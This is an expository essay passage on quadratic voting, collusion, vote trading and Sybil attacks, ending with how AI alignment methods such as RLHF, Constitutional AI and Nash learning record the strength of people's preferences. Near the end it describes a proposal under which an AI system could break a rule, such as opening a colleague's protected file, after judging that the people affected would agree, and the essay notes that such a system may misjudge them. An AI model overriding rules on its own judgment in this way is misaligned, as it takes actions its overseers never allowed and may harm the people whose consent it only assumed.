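Posner and Weyl suggest charging people a share of their income for votes instead of a fixed number of dollars. Laurence and Sher work out the ideal version, in which v votes cost v²/b. In the table, this makes votes five times as expensive for the rich, so a rich person and a poor person who care equally buy the same number. The proposal then passes exactly when each poor person's gain exceeds 0.25, as it should. Laurence and Sher prove that, among rules that set prices according to what a dollar is worth to each voter, only this one always picks the better option.

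Someone has to decide how b, the welfare a person gets from a dollar, changes with wealth. If a person with ten times as much wealth gets a tenth as much welfare from a dollar, votes should cost a share of wealth, perhaps 1 per cent for one vote and 4 per cent for two. Someone with $10 million would then pay 200 times as much as someone with $50,000 for the same number of votes. But if b is inversely proportional to the square root of wealth, the richer person should pay only about 14 times as much. If that lower price is right, charging her the higher one would leave her with about a fourteenth of the votes she should have.

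Laurence and Sher think data alone cannot settle this, because the answer partly depends on a moral judgement about how much it matters to help people at different levels of wealth. They do not want to build such a judgement into the basic rules of a democracy. They also expect many people to find any wealth test for voting offensive, even one that favours the poor. In practice, a price based on income would also undercharge an heir who lives off savings, while a price based on wealth would let a person with no wealth get unlimited votes for free.

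Giving voters equal credits avoids these problems. Posner and Weyl mentioned this in 2015 as an option for readers unpersuaded by their other arguments. According to Election Law Blog, by the time of their book *Radical Markets* they were advocating credits instead of literal vote buying. Laurence and Sher also consider credits promising.

If the proposal in the table is the only question on the ballot, voting with credits gives the same result as majority rule, so the proposal wrongly passes when each poor person would gain less than 0.25. Adding a second question can help. Suppose there is also a vote about schools that is worth 1 unit to everyone. Each rich person casts 7.1 votes against the original proposal. If each poor person would gain only 0.1 from it, she casts about one vote for it and spends her remaining credits on the schools vote, so the proposal rightly fails by 141 votes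 to 80. It passes once the gain exceeds about 0.18, so the result is wrong only when the gain is between 0.18 and 0.25. A different second question would change these figures.

People with equal credits may not be equally able to use them well. Estlund imagines a debate in which both sides may speak for sixty minutes, but one side lacks the leisure or strength to go beyond fifty. Similarly, a nurse who works nights may lack the time or energy to study ten unfamiliar questions before dividing 100 credits among them. A property developer with the same credits can pay someone to study the proposals, and can buy advertisements urging other people to spend their credits on the question that matters to him. A trade association can tell its members which votes will be close.

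Majority rule also favours people with time, information and organisation, but its simpler ballot gives them fewer ways to use these advantages. Under majority rule, a voter who knows which side she is on cannot waste her vote by putting too much of it on the wrong question. A government that wanted credits to give people a roughly equal say would need to keep ballots short, explain the questions clearly, and perhaps fund groups that advise poor voters.

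### Waiting and walking away

Wealth can also affect bargaining, even when nobody sells votes. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $100, and both get nothing if they fail. One has $10,000 in savings and the other has none. For both, utility is the square root of total wealth. The Nash bargaining solution gives the poor person about $33. The first few dollars matter so much to her that she would accept a small sum rather than risk getting nothing, while the rich person would lose little utility if the negotiation failed.

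The poor person may also find it harder to wait. In Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, the split was nearly even because both people were equally patient. If the richer person has savings and values a dollar in the next round at 99 cents now, while the poorer person values it at 90 cents, the richer person gets 91 or 92 per cent, depending on who makes the first offer. A union without a strike fund is in a weaker position for the same reason.

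Having an alternative deal also helps a bargainer. If the rich person can get $40 from another deal and the poor person has no alternative, the disagreement point favours the rich person. Suppose this time that both are risk-neutral. The Nash solution then gives the rich person $70, which is the $40 plus half of the remaining $60, and the poor person $30.

*Wealth, Power, and Equality* describes an extreme case in which a patient will die without a cure that only one doctor has, and the doctor will provide it only if the patient becomes his servant. The patient accepts, but consent is not valid when a person has no decent alternative. He gets such bad terms because he wants an agreement so badly. In the earlier trade between A and B, each person gained by caring more about one issue than the other. But a person who cares intensely about reaching any agreement at all gets worse terms, because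 the other side can demand more.

A community can reduce this disadvantage by improving what poor people get if talks fail. Unemployment benefits let a worker refuse a bad offer, and a legal limit on pollution protects villagers who cannot afford to move away.

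## Collusion, vote trading and false identities

Under quadratic voting, a person's tenth vote costs much more than her first. Ten votes from one person cost $100, but one vote from each of ten people costs $10 in all. More generally, V votes spread evenly over n people cost V²/n dollars. Someone who wants ten votes can therefore save $90 by finding nine friends to share the purchase, or by pretending to be ten people. The rising price, which makes votes reflect strength of preference when people act alone, also encourages collusion and false identities.

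### Buying votes together

In the earlier example with dollars, Ann and Bob each valued an extra vote at 20 cents, so they bought 0.1 votes each and lost to Carol's 0.3. Neither considered that their votes also helped the other. If they agree to count both gains, each values an extra vote at 40 cents and buys 0.2 votes. Option 0 then wins by 0.4 to 0.3, although it is worth only $2 in total and option 1 is worth $3.

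If m people each value their option at u and perceive a pivotality of p, each buys pu/2 votes when acting alone. If each counts the whole group's gain, she keeps buying until 2v = pmu, so she buys m times as many. One person with m accounts also buys m times as many votes, because the price starts low again in each account and she buys pu/2 votes through each. With two accounts, Carol would buy 0.6 votes and win again.

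Ann and Bob's agreement is fragile because each is tempted to break it secretly. Leaving refunds aside, the agreement costs Ann an extra 3 cents and brings option 0 an extra 0.2 votes, which are worth 4 cents to her. But if Bob keeps his promise and she secretly goes back to 0.1 votes, she saves 3 cents and loses only 2 cents' worth of influence.

### How large a conspiracy would have to be

Weyl argues that this temptation and the reactions of other voters would deter most conspiracies. In the 2015 version of his paper on robustness, he estimates how many conspirators it would take to seriously distort a vote the size of California's referendum on same-sex marriage. He assumes that a few people care enormously about the outcome and takes the worst case, in which the conspirators are the people on one side who care most.

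| What Weyl assumes | Conspirators needed |
|---|---|
| Nobody suspects them, and they all keep their promises | 3 to 7 |
| Nobody suspects them, but they may break their promises | Nearly 100 |
| Other voters know that a conspiracy is likely | About 1,000 |

The third number is the largest because voters who expect a conspiracy also expect a closer result, so they buy more votes and the conspirators have to outbid them. If voters expected a conspiracy of 100 people, inefficiency would rise from about 0.06 to 0.5 per cent.

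These results are approximations, and the reassuring one holds only if the public expects a secret conspiracy. The first result is alarming. When nobody would pay more than $10,000 to defeat a popular proposal, its supporters' lead settled at about 100 votes, which would cost one opponent $10,000 to overturn. Two opponents could do it for $2,500 each, and ten could do it for $100 each. In a group of a million, an opponent who would pay almost $10,000 is rare, but there may be thousands who would pay $100. Weyl accepts that a small, unsuspected group could do lasting damage in this case, however large the electorate. The temptation to break promises doesn't do much to prevent this, because once one of two conspirators has bought half the votes, the other has a strong reason to buy the rest.

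Weyl estimates that a single person would need one or two dozen false identities if nobody suspects fraud, and hundreds of thousands if voters expect it. He thinks the authorities would probably notice even the smaller fraud, because it would involve large purchases of votes. Detection is plausible at a polling station but less so online.

The older scheme that grew out of Vickrey's work is much easier to defeat, because people pay only if their own report changes the result. If Ann and Bob each claim that option 0 is worth $100 to them, either claim alone beats Carol's $3, so neither of them pays anything or has any reason to back out. Under quadratic voting they would at least have to pay for their exaggeration.

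Under majority rule, two people who agree and would both vote anyway gain nothing by coordinating, though a party can gain by getting its supporters to the polls. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* that the advantage of organising levels off under majority rule once a group's members all vote and know which side to support. He argues that it keeps growing under quadratic voting, because each member of a larger group has a reason to buy more votes. Hanson later added that groups can also gain under either rule by trading votes among themselves.

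One reader replied that Hanson had it backwards. The reader argued that the more steeply the price of votes rises, the more a person gains by getting votes from someone else, and that one person, one vote is like a price that rises infinitely steeply. This is right about a voter who wants more influence than one vote gives her, since under majority rule she can get more votes only from other people. Weyl agrees that this makes the incentive to collude stronger under majority rule, and adds that outsiders do not react by casting more votes. But under majority rule such a voter has to find people who would otherwise have stayed at home or voted the other way. Quadratic voting with money also rewards coordination among people who agree and would have voted anyway, which seems easier to arrange.

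### Swapping credits

Equal credits remove that advantage. If Ann and Bob have the same priorities, each already divides 100 credits in the way that suits both, so an agreement adds nothing. People with different priorities can gain from one. Suppose Carol cares only about a park and her neighbour Dan only about a library. Without an agreement, each puts all 100 credits on their own issue and casts 10 votes. If they both split their credits evenly, each casts about 7.07 votes on each issue, and the park and the library get about 14.1 votes each.

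Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, prove that this even split is the best two such voters can do, and that it multiplies the votes for each one's cause by √2. If k people who each care about a different issue trade in the same way, each person puts 100/k credits on every issue and casts 10/√k votes on it. Each issue then gets 10√k votes, √k times as many as before. A group of 100 traders can therefore cast 100 votes for each member's favourite cause, while someone who cares just as much but has no partners can cast only 10.

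People can also swap votes to save credits. In an example from Casella and Macé, two voters take the same side on two issues. One wants to spend 4 credits on the first issue, and the other wants to spend 4 on the second. If each instead spends 1 credit on both issues, each issue still gets two votes and each voter saves 2 credits. Georgescu and colleagues analyse bargains of this kind, in which the totals stay the same, no participant is worse off and at least one gains. An official who looked only at the totals could not detect such a bargain.

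Voters can gain from trading votes even if they are on opposite sides of every issue. In the earlier example, A valued two issues at 9 and 1, and B, on the other side of both, valued them at 1 and 9. Suppose they are two voters in a large electorate. If they vote separately, A casts 9.9 votes on the first issue and B casts 1.1 against, for a net 8.8 votes for A's side. If both divide their credits evenly between the issues and support A on the first and B on the second, they add 14.1 votes to each one's more important cause. This is the same trade as in the Nash solution, so a rule against collusion would forbid some of the exchanges that bargaining is meant to allow.

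*Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) concludes that collusion seems impossible to avoid in voting, and compares it to forming a political party. If every voter has the same number of credits, a party could tell its members to divide theirs across its whole platform. The party would then get more votes from the same credits than single-issue voters would.

Yu and colleagues studied grants from Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards projects for past work. Its chosen voters used a quadratic rule in the first round, and Optimism later tried averages and medians, which also have problems. For example, if an average leaves out everyone who gave a project nothing, ten opponents can halve the average of its ten supporters by each giving it a tiny amount.

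### Secret ballots and identity checks

A promise to swap votes is worth little if nobody can check it. In *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, Park and Rivest describe the rule as "inherently susceptible to collusion". They don't claim to solve the problem, but they show how election officials could make such deals harder to enforce. Hiding which side a person supports is not enough, because the size of her payment can also reveal how she voted.

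Suppose an organiser finds two people who already share his view and pays each of them to spend exactly $42.13 on votes. If officials publish a list of payments without names, he can check that both complied by looking for two entries of $42.13. When one vote costs a cent, the recruits buy about 130 votes between them for $84.26, half of what he would have paid to buy that many himself. Park and Rivest therefore want officials to keep individual amounts secret and reveal only the totals. In their illustration, a voter shows her identity document, pays cash for a block of wax whose weight matches her number of votes, and drops it into her candidate's box. Officials melt the wax in each box before weighing it, so nobody can tell how large each block was.

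Secrecy is harder to defend when the voters are representatives. The Colorado judge who objected to anonymous ballots in the legislature wanted constituents to be able to see how their members voted. If legislators published their quadratic ballots, their colleagues could also see who had kept their side of a vote trade.

A secret ballot offers no protection against false identities, since a person with ten accounts already knows how each will vote. Giving every account the same 100 free credits makes this fraud more attractive. Staff at polling stations can check names against a register, but many online organisations identify their members only by their cryptocurrency wallets.

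Such organisations often give people votes in proportion to the tokens they own. Counting the square root of each holding instead would restrain rich members only if they could not divide their tokens among many wallets. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculates the cost of such an attack on five of these organisations if they adopted square-root voting. Matching the honest voters would cost between 1,172 and 4,039 times less than under ordinary token voting. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the attack would cost $74,900 instead of about $300 million. In a single wallet, the same $74,900 would provide only 1/259 of the votes needed. The calculation assumes that honest members keep their old voting weights. If they also opened more wallets, the result would depend partly on who opened the most.

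Making wallets more expensive gives only limited protection against false identities. If each wallet costs c dollars to open, an attacker gets the most votes per dollar by putting c dollars' worth of tokens in each, which yields 1/(2√c) votes per dollar. Making wallets a hundred times as expensive therefore cuts the attacker's votes per dollar by a factor of only ten. A small fee will not stop most false accounts, so an identity check has to.

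### Quadratic funding at Gitcoin

Some of the best evidence about collusion with real money comes from quadratic funding, a method related to quadratic voting. A vote usually chooses between options, while quadratic funding decides how much money each project gets. People donate to the projects they like, and a sponsor adds a subsidy. If the donations to a project are c₁, c₂ and so on, the formula awards it:

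(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A single donation of $100 receives no subsidy, but a hundred donations of $1 produce an award of $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. The idea is that each donor considers only her own benefit, so a project that helps many people needs a larger subsidy. Under standard assumptions, including selfish donors and a large enough subsidy fund, this subsidy leads to the funding level with the greatest total benefit after costs.

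Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, began using the formula in the late 2010s. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, report that its funding rounds usually have between $50,000 and $200,000 for subsidies. The formula often calls for more, so Gitcoin scales the subsidies down to fit, and a project that gets more leaves less for the others.

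This makes coordination valuable even when nobody cheats. Miller and colleagues prove that the formula overspends if donors care about each other's benefit as well as their own. In their example, one project benefits two people, and another benefits only one person, whose many friends donate for her sake. As the number of friends grows, her project gets nearly the whole fund. Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds on the platform. Six complained that the formula gave too much to the most popular projects, and some called it "a popularity contest".

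Other donors may not have been real people. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* describes a project with 207 donor wallets that were all created at about the same time, gave similar amounts and supported no other project. If each had donated $1, the formula would have awarded the project $42,849 before scaling, for $207 in donations. Projects can also pay for support. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* reports that projects did better in several funding programmes, including Gitcoin's, when they promised their donors tokens.

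Gitcoin responded with identity checks that required people to link social media accounts and pay some tokens. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) points out that real people can still collude when each has only one account. Gitcoin therefore also began to give less weight to donors who seemed to act together.

One method reduces the subsidy for pairs of donors who often support the same projects. The subsidy is a sum over pairs, and without the reduction, two people who give $1 each produce an award of $4, so their pair adds $2 to what they gave. *Pairwise coordination subsidies* describes this method, and Gitcoin used it for the official results of its seventh round. A later method sorts donors into groups and, in its simplest form, treats each group as one donor. Ten unconnected people who give $1 each produce an award of $100, but the award falls to $20 if they form two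 groups of five and to $10 if they form one group. Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf* gives the example of four employees of one company, who are real people but only partly independent, so they deserve a smaller subsidy but not a ban.

Miller and colleagues developed a version of this for Gitcoin. In its first year and a half, 89 per cent of the platform's rounds used it, and it distributed just over $4 million. The managers they interviewed preferred it, and it produced more welfare in simulations with donors who cared about each other. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own design, and wide adoption doesn't show that better projects got the money.

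I would be more worried about such discounts in political votes.

The renters in Cambridge would vote alike because the same decision threatened all their homes, and a formula could not easily distinguish them from colluders. Discounting their votes would weaken the kind of minority Dahl worried about. Actual colluders could support a few unrelated causes to look independent.

### Losses to people outside the trade

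Many alliances are open and admirable, although the word "collusion" suggests cheating. A contributor to the online discussion *quadratic voting and collusion* mentions the Teamsters union's support for the civil rights movement, and argues that people who want to win should persuade others to spend votes on their cause. Persuasion differs from Dan and Carol's swap because it makes someone care about the cause, whereas Dan still cares nothing for the park. But Dan and Carol both gain from their swap, so any objection to it must rest on its effect on other people.

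William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 how serious that effect can be. In their example, which Casella and Macé reproduce, three voters face six proposals that would all pass under majority rule. Each pair of voters then makes one trade, in which both give up a vote on a proposal worth 2 to them in order to defeat one worth −4.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
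| After 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After 1 and 2 also trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After 1 and 3 also trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade leaves both traders better off by 2 and the third voter worse off by 6. By the end, all six proposals have failed and everyone is worse off than before. A follow-up article from 1975, *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the same thing can happen when proposals need unanimous support. Giving everyone a veto therefore doesn't prevent this if pairs can trade their vetoes. Nash's bargainers avoid it because everyone has to accept the whole package, and nobody would accept less than she gets without a deal.

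Casella and Macé report that if groups of any size can trade votes, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Other sequences may never settle, and the stable outcome need not maximize total welfare. Selling votes for cash has mixed results in the models they survey. If a coordinator allows trades only when every member of the majority offers to sell, any trade benefits some people and harms nobody. In another model, where each side gets power in proportion to its votes and people know only their own preferences, no voter can expect to lose from the market. But in a competitive market where the winning side gets everything, almost everyone offers to sell, and a single buyer ends up with a majority of the votes. If the electorate is large enough, expected welfare is then lower than under majority rule. When such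 a market includes a known minority, that minority wins about half the time in a very large electorate, however small its share of the voters.

Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading and vote markets are usually inefficient, and they see more promise in rules that let each person move votes among her own issues. Equal credits let people do this, but Carol and Dan's swap reintroduces trading between people. Suppose a neighbour spends all 100 credits against the park. If nobody trades, she ties with Carol at 10 votes each. After the swap she loses 14.1 to 10, although she may care as much as Carol does.

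These advantages would roughly cancel out if everyone belonged to an equally large trading group, but a union or trade association can match its members with partners more easily than scattered individuals can find their own. A town could try to make trading fairer by letting anyone post an offer on a public exchange. But traders would need proof that their partners had voted as promised, and an employer or landlord could demand the same proof from people afraid to refuse.

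## How intensity is recorded when people set rules for AI

Few of the rules that AI systems follow come from a vote. Companies usually collect people's views in other ways and turn them into training data or written principles, and some researchers want to turn them into mathematical specifications. Most of these ways of collecting views record which option a person prefers but not how strongly.

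### Training data, principles and specifications

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text. Its developer then trains it further to give answers that people like. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

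Suppose three annotators compare two chatbot answers to someone who asks whether she can take two painkillers together. Ann and Bob slightly prefer the short answer. Carol, whose brother died of an overdose, strongly prefers the longer one, which includes a warning. The training data will contain two choices for the short answer and one for the longer one, but not the strength of each preference. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's choice when several annotators judge the same pair of answers, so a vote of five to four leaves the same record as a unanimous one.

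If the developer keeps the individual choices, has unlimited data and uses a reward model that can give any answer any score, the model ranks answers by their Borda score, which comes from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60 annotators rank answer A first, B second and C third, while 40 rank B first, C second and A third. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70 per cent, so B gets the highest score even though most annotators prefer A.

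This can help a minority that hates the majority's favourite, because ranking an answer last lowers its score more than ranking it second. But last place may also reflect a mild dislike. The scores also depend on which alternatives the annotators see. If the developer's sample contains four nearly identical versions of B, each wins only 58 per cent of its comparisons, and A comes first. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

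Written principles can replace many of these comparisons. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, summarise Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles and then trains on the revisions. The developer also uses the principles to judge further answers, and trains a reward model on those judgements.

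In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to help write a list of rules for an AI chatbot. The exercise was called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add statements of their own. The votes did not record how strongly people felt, so someone who thought a statement was vital and someone who found it vaguely sensible would both have voted "agree".

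The organisers used Polis, an online platform that sorts participants into groups with similar voting records and identifies statements with support in every group. It scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. If 70 per cent of each of two groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.49. If 95 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other agree, it scores 0.43, although the average is still 70 per cent. This method resembles the Nash solution, but it multiplies shares of people instead of gains. It gives some protection to a minority large and united enough to form a group, regardless of how strongly its members care.

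In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked about 1,000 people in various countries to rank alternative answers to sensitive prompts, and changed some of its rules in response. A ranking doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one answer to another. Anthropic's own staff wrote most of the constitution it published for Claude in 2026. People who write such a document can give extra weight to those with the most at stake, but a reader usually can't tell from the text whether they did.

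Some researchers want to express safety rules in mathematics so that software can check whether a system obeys them. Levine and colleagues mention the possibility of writing shared rules as logical specifications and each person's interests as something like a computer program. A specification for an AI system that runs a waterworks might require that the chance of too much chlorine in any hour stay below one in a million. Dialysis patients may have fought hard for that limit while everyone else was indifferent, but the formula contains only the limit. Engineers could instead write a formula that weighs safety against cost, but they would then have to choose the weights, and so decide how much one person's loss counts against another's.

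### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Comparisons contain some information about intensity, because people choose less consistently when they hardly care. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption, a person picks the answer she prefers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). Here d is the gap in utility between the two answers, on a scale where no gap exceeds 1, and β measures how consistently people follow their preferences. If β is 5, a person picks her preferred answer 62 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99 per cent of the time when it is 1. A developer who could ask Carol the same question hundreds of times, and get a fresh answer each time, would learn how much she cared.

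Developers usually have only a few answers from each of many people, which is much less informative. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a population like the following to show what can go wrong. Of every 100 annotators, 20 value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while 80 value B at 0.1 and A at 0. A is worth 20 in total and B 8. The 20 pick A 99 per cent of the time and the 80 pick it 38 per cent of the time, so A wins about half of all comparisons, as it would if no one had a preference.

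Now suppose there are 99 answers like B and one like A. Every comparison still splits evenly, so the developer has only a one in 100 chance of choosing A. The developer will almost certainly choose an answer worth 8 when one worth 20 is available.

Gölz and colleagues call this loss "distortion". To measure it, they divide the average utility people would get under the best available policy by the average utility they get under the policy a method produces. A policy is a rule for choosing answers, possibly at random. A method's distortion is the largest this ratio can be for any population, with unlimited annotators and utilities between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, while 2.5 means people may get only 40 per cent of the average utility they could have had.

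They prove that if each annotator makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The formula reflects how quickly choices respond to utility. When β is 5 and a person is almost indifferent, each extra 0.01 of utility raises the chance that she picks an answer by about 1.25 percentage points. A gap of 1 raises that chance by about 49 points, not the 125 that this rate would give, because the chance starts at 50 per cent and cannot pass 100. Per unit of utility, the mildest preferences therefore affect the data 2.53 times as much as the strongest ones. That ratio is also the smallest distortion that any method can guarantee.

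| β | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Smallest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF when the model may drift freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss grows as people choose more consistently. When β is very high, someone who barely cares picks the option they prefer almost as reliably as someone who cares a lot, so comparisons become ordinary votes.

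Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit in the third column. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in a direct comparison. (Its name refers to Nash's theory of games, not to his bargaining solution.) The chosen mixture therefore can't lose on average to the alternative with the highest average utility, which limits how much worse it can be. Gölz and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds when the developer limits how far the model may drift.

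RLHF can do much worse under such a limit. Suppose β is 5, and 97 of every 100 annotators value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The other three value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model learns mainly that B beats C 3.6 per cent of the time and A beats C 3.2 per cent of the time, so it scores B above A. Suppose also that the language model almost never produces C, and the limit prevents it from changing enough to start. Training then pushes it towards B, which is worth 0.03 on average, instead of A, which is worth 0.19. RLHF here favours a minority with an intense preference, though the minority is too small to justify choosing B. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with β.

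These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then used other ratings to test how well the resulting policies served different groups. For the group that did worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning its members got 78 per cent of what the best single policy would have given them. Brodkey and colleagues reduced this to 1.08 with a method that can treat groups differently. A chatbot company could do the same using what it knows from users' settings and saved conversations. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

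Personalisation works well for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. A company can't let each user choose whether its chatbot will help them build weapons, because that rule protects other people.

Another remedy is to ask each person more questions. If the developer asked the 20 and the 80 about A and B twice, and they answered afresh each time, they would give the same answer both times in 62 per cent of cases. People who didn't care would do so in 50 per cent. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across a population. They add that the time a person takes to choose also gives information about how much she cares. But extra questions help only if the developer uses a method that looks for patterns in each person's answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for a wide class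 of methods that includes RLHF and Nash learning, their lower limit still applies however many comparisons each person makes.

### Products, averages and simulated bargains

A developer can also learn a separate set of scores for each group of users and combine them. Zhong and colleagues (2024) study this approach in theory in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, and one objective they consider is the product of the groups' utilities, as in the Nash solution. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person is not enough for this, because it cannot show which of two answers has the larger product.

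Suppose a chatbot can answer questions about drug doses directly, answer them cautiously or refuse. One group of users gains 1 from direct answers, 0.6 from cautious ones and nothing from refusals. A second group gains nothing from direct answers, 0.7 from cautious ones and 1 from refusals. The product of the two groups' gains is largest for cautious answers, at 0.42. This would still be true if the first group were four times as large as the second, although RLHF on everyone's pooled comparisons would then favour direct answers.

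Like the Nash solution, this method ignores how much one group cares compared with another, but its result depends on how the developer defines the groups. If an engineer splits the first group into two with identical preferences, its gain enters the product twice, and the best policy gives direct answers a sixth of the time. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, list several later methods, including some that focus on whichever group does worst. They conclude that the results depend strongly on how a method combines the groups' utilities, and warn that groups may misreport their preferences to influence the model.

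A recent study of heart transplants collected much more cardinal information using only comparisons. In the United States, rules determine which patient is offered each donated heart. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people what they wanted these rules to achieve. Each question showed two possible sets of national results. In one example, the second set meant 0.7 more years of life per donated heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged areas. Respondents could choose either set or say they were too close to call.

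A single answer to such a question shows only which set a person prefers, but the amounts changed between questions, so a series of answers showed how much of one goal the person would give up for another. The researchers' algorithm chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, and needed about 40 questions per person to estimate the weights they gave to six goals. On average, respondents gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. They gave 0.12 to the overall transplant rate, about 0.1 each to the rates for two disadvantaged groups, and 0.04 to shorter journeys for the hearts. The weights correctly predicted 76 per cent of answers to ten further questions, or 80 per cent excluding answers of "too close to call".

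Before averaging the weights, the researchers put everyone on a common scale. In the version in their appendix, they scale each person's weights so that the squares add up to 1. This is the same arithmetic as quadratic voting with equal credits, and it has the same limitation. Someone who desperately wants to improve the system has no more influence than someone who finds the survey mildly interesting. The researchers sent the survey to academic communities, so it probably reached few people waiting for a heart transplant.

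The researchers then used the averaged weights to design an allocation policy and tested it in a simulation with data from April to December 2019. By those weights, the policy achieved 95 per cent of what was possible with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. But a simple policy of giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life achieved 92 per cent, so most of the improvement did not require knowing the respondents' exact weights. The more elaborate policy did better for patients from disadvantaged areas, raising their transplant rate from 61 to 66 per cent.

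Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system should sometimes estimate people's preferences for itself. Their theory, resource-rational contractualism, starts from the idea that people should act on terms that everyone affected would accept. Working out those terms takes time and computing power, so the system should follow the usual rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation only when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. In one example, a system must decide whether to open a colleague's protected file when it cannot reach the colleague.

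One proposal is to measure an agreement by the product of everyone's gains, as Nash did, and then subtract the cost of finding it. The subtraction makes the result depend on the units of utility. Suppose following a rule gives a product of 2 at a cost of 1, and simulating a negotiation gives a product of 3 at a cost of 3. The rule scores higher, 1 to 0. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, the products become 20 and 30, and the simulation scores higher, 27 to 19. The Nash solution would choose the same agreement in both cases, but the system cannot decide whether to look for it without fixing a unit for each person's utility.

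Levine and colleagues tested models on 240 short cases that an AI system might face. In half of them, following a common rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the other half, everyone would gain if the system broke the rule. Models told to follow rules did well on the first half and badly on the second. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the two approaches were in between on both accuracy and computation.

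The researchers wrote the cases and chose the correct answers by judging what the imaginary people in each case would agree to. The results therefore show that the models could follow the researchers' reasoning about those people. No real people reported how much they cared about anything, and a model that misjudged real people could break a rule after wrongly concluding that they would have agreed.

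### An experiment with quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people state their own priorities, and in one experiment people used it to choose how a language model should behave. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, recruited 114 people in the United States who used generative AI and paid them $30 each. The participants considered a language model's summary of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussing it first with a chatbot and then with one another on Inclusive.AI, an online platform the researchers had built with a grant from OpenAI. They then had 48 hours to vote on whether to keep the model as it was, have it provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

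The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the vote. Two versions used quadratic voting, with tokens as the credits. The other two used what the researchers called weighted voting, in which votes were proportional to tokens. Under each rule, one version gave everyone the same number of tokens, and the other gave 80 per cent of the tokens to 20 per cent of the participants, to imitate the influence of early adopters. The table shows the average share of their tokens that participants put on each option.

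| Version | People | Keep the model | More facts | User feedback | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 tokens | 30 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Weighted, 20/80 tokens | 28 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

"More facts" came first in every version. Its lead was smallest under quadratic voting with unequal tokens, at two percentage points. With 30 people who differed widely in how they spent their tokens, that gap could easily be chance, and so could the difference between 43 and 39 per cent in the two versions with equal tokens.

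The figures in the table give every participant the same weight, even in the versions where a few people held most of the tokens, and they count tokens before any square roots are taken, so they are not election results. Someone who puts 64 tokens on facts and 36 on emotions casts 8 votes for facts and 6 for emotions, so facts gets 64 per cent of her tokens but 57 per cent of her votes. The table therefore shows what people wanted to support but not how each counting rule would have changed the totals.

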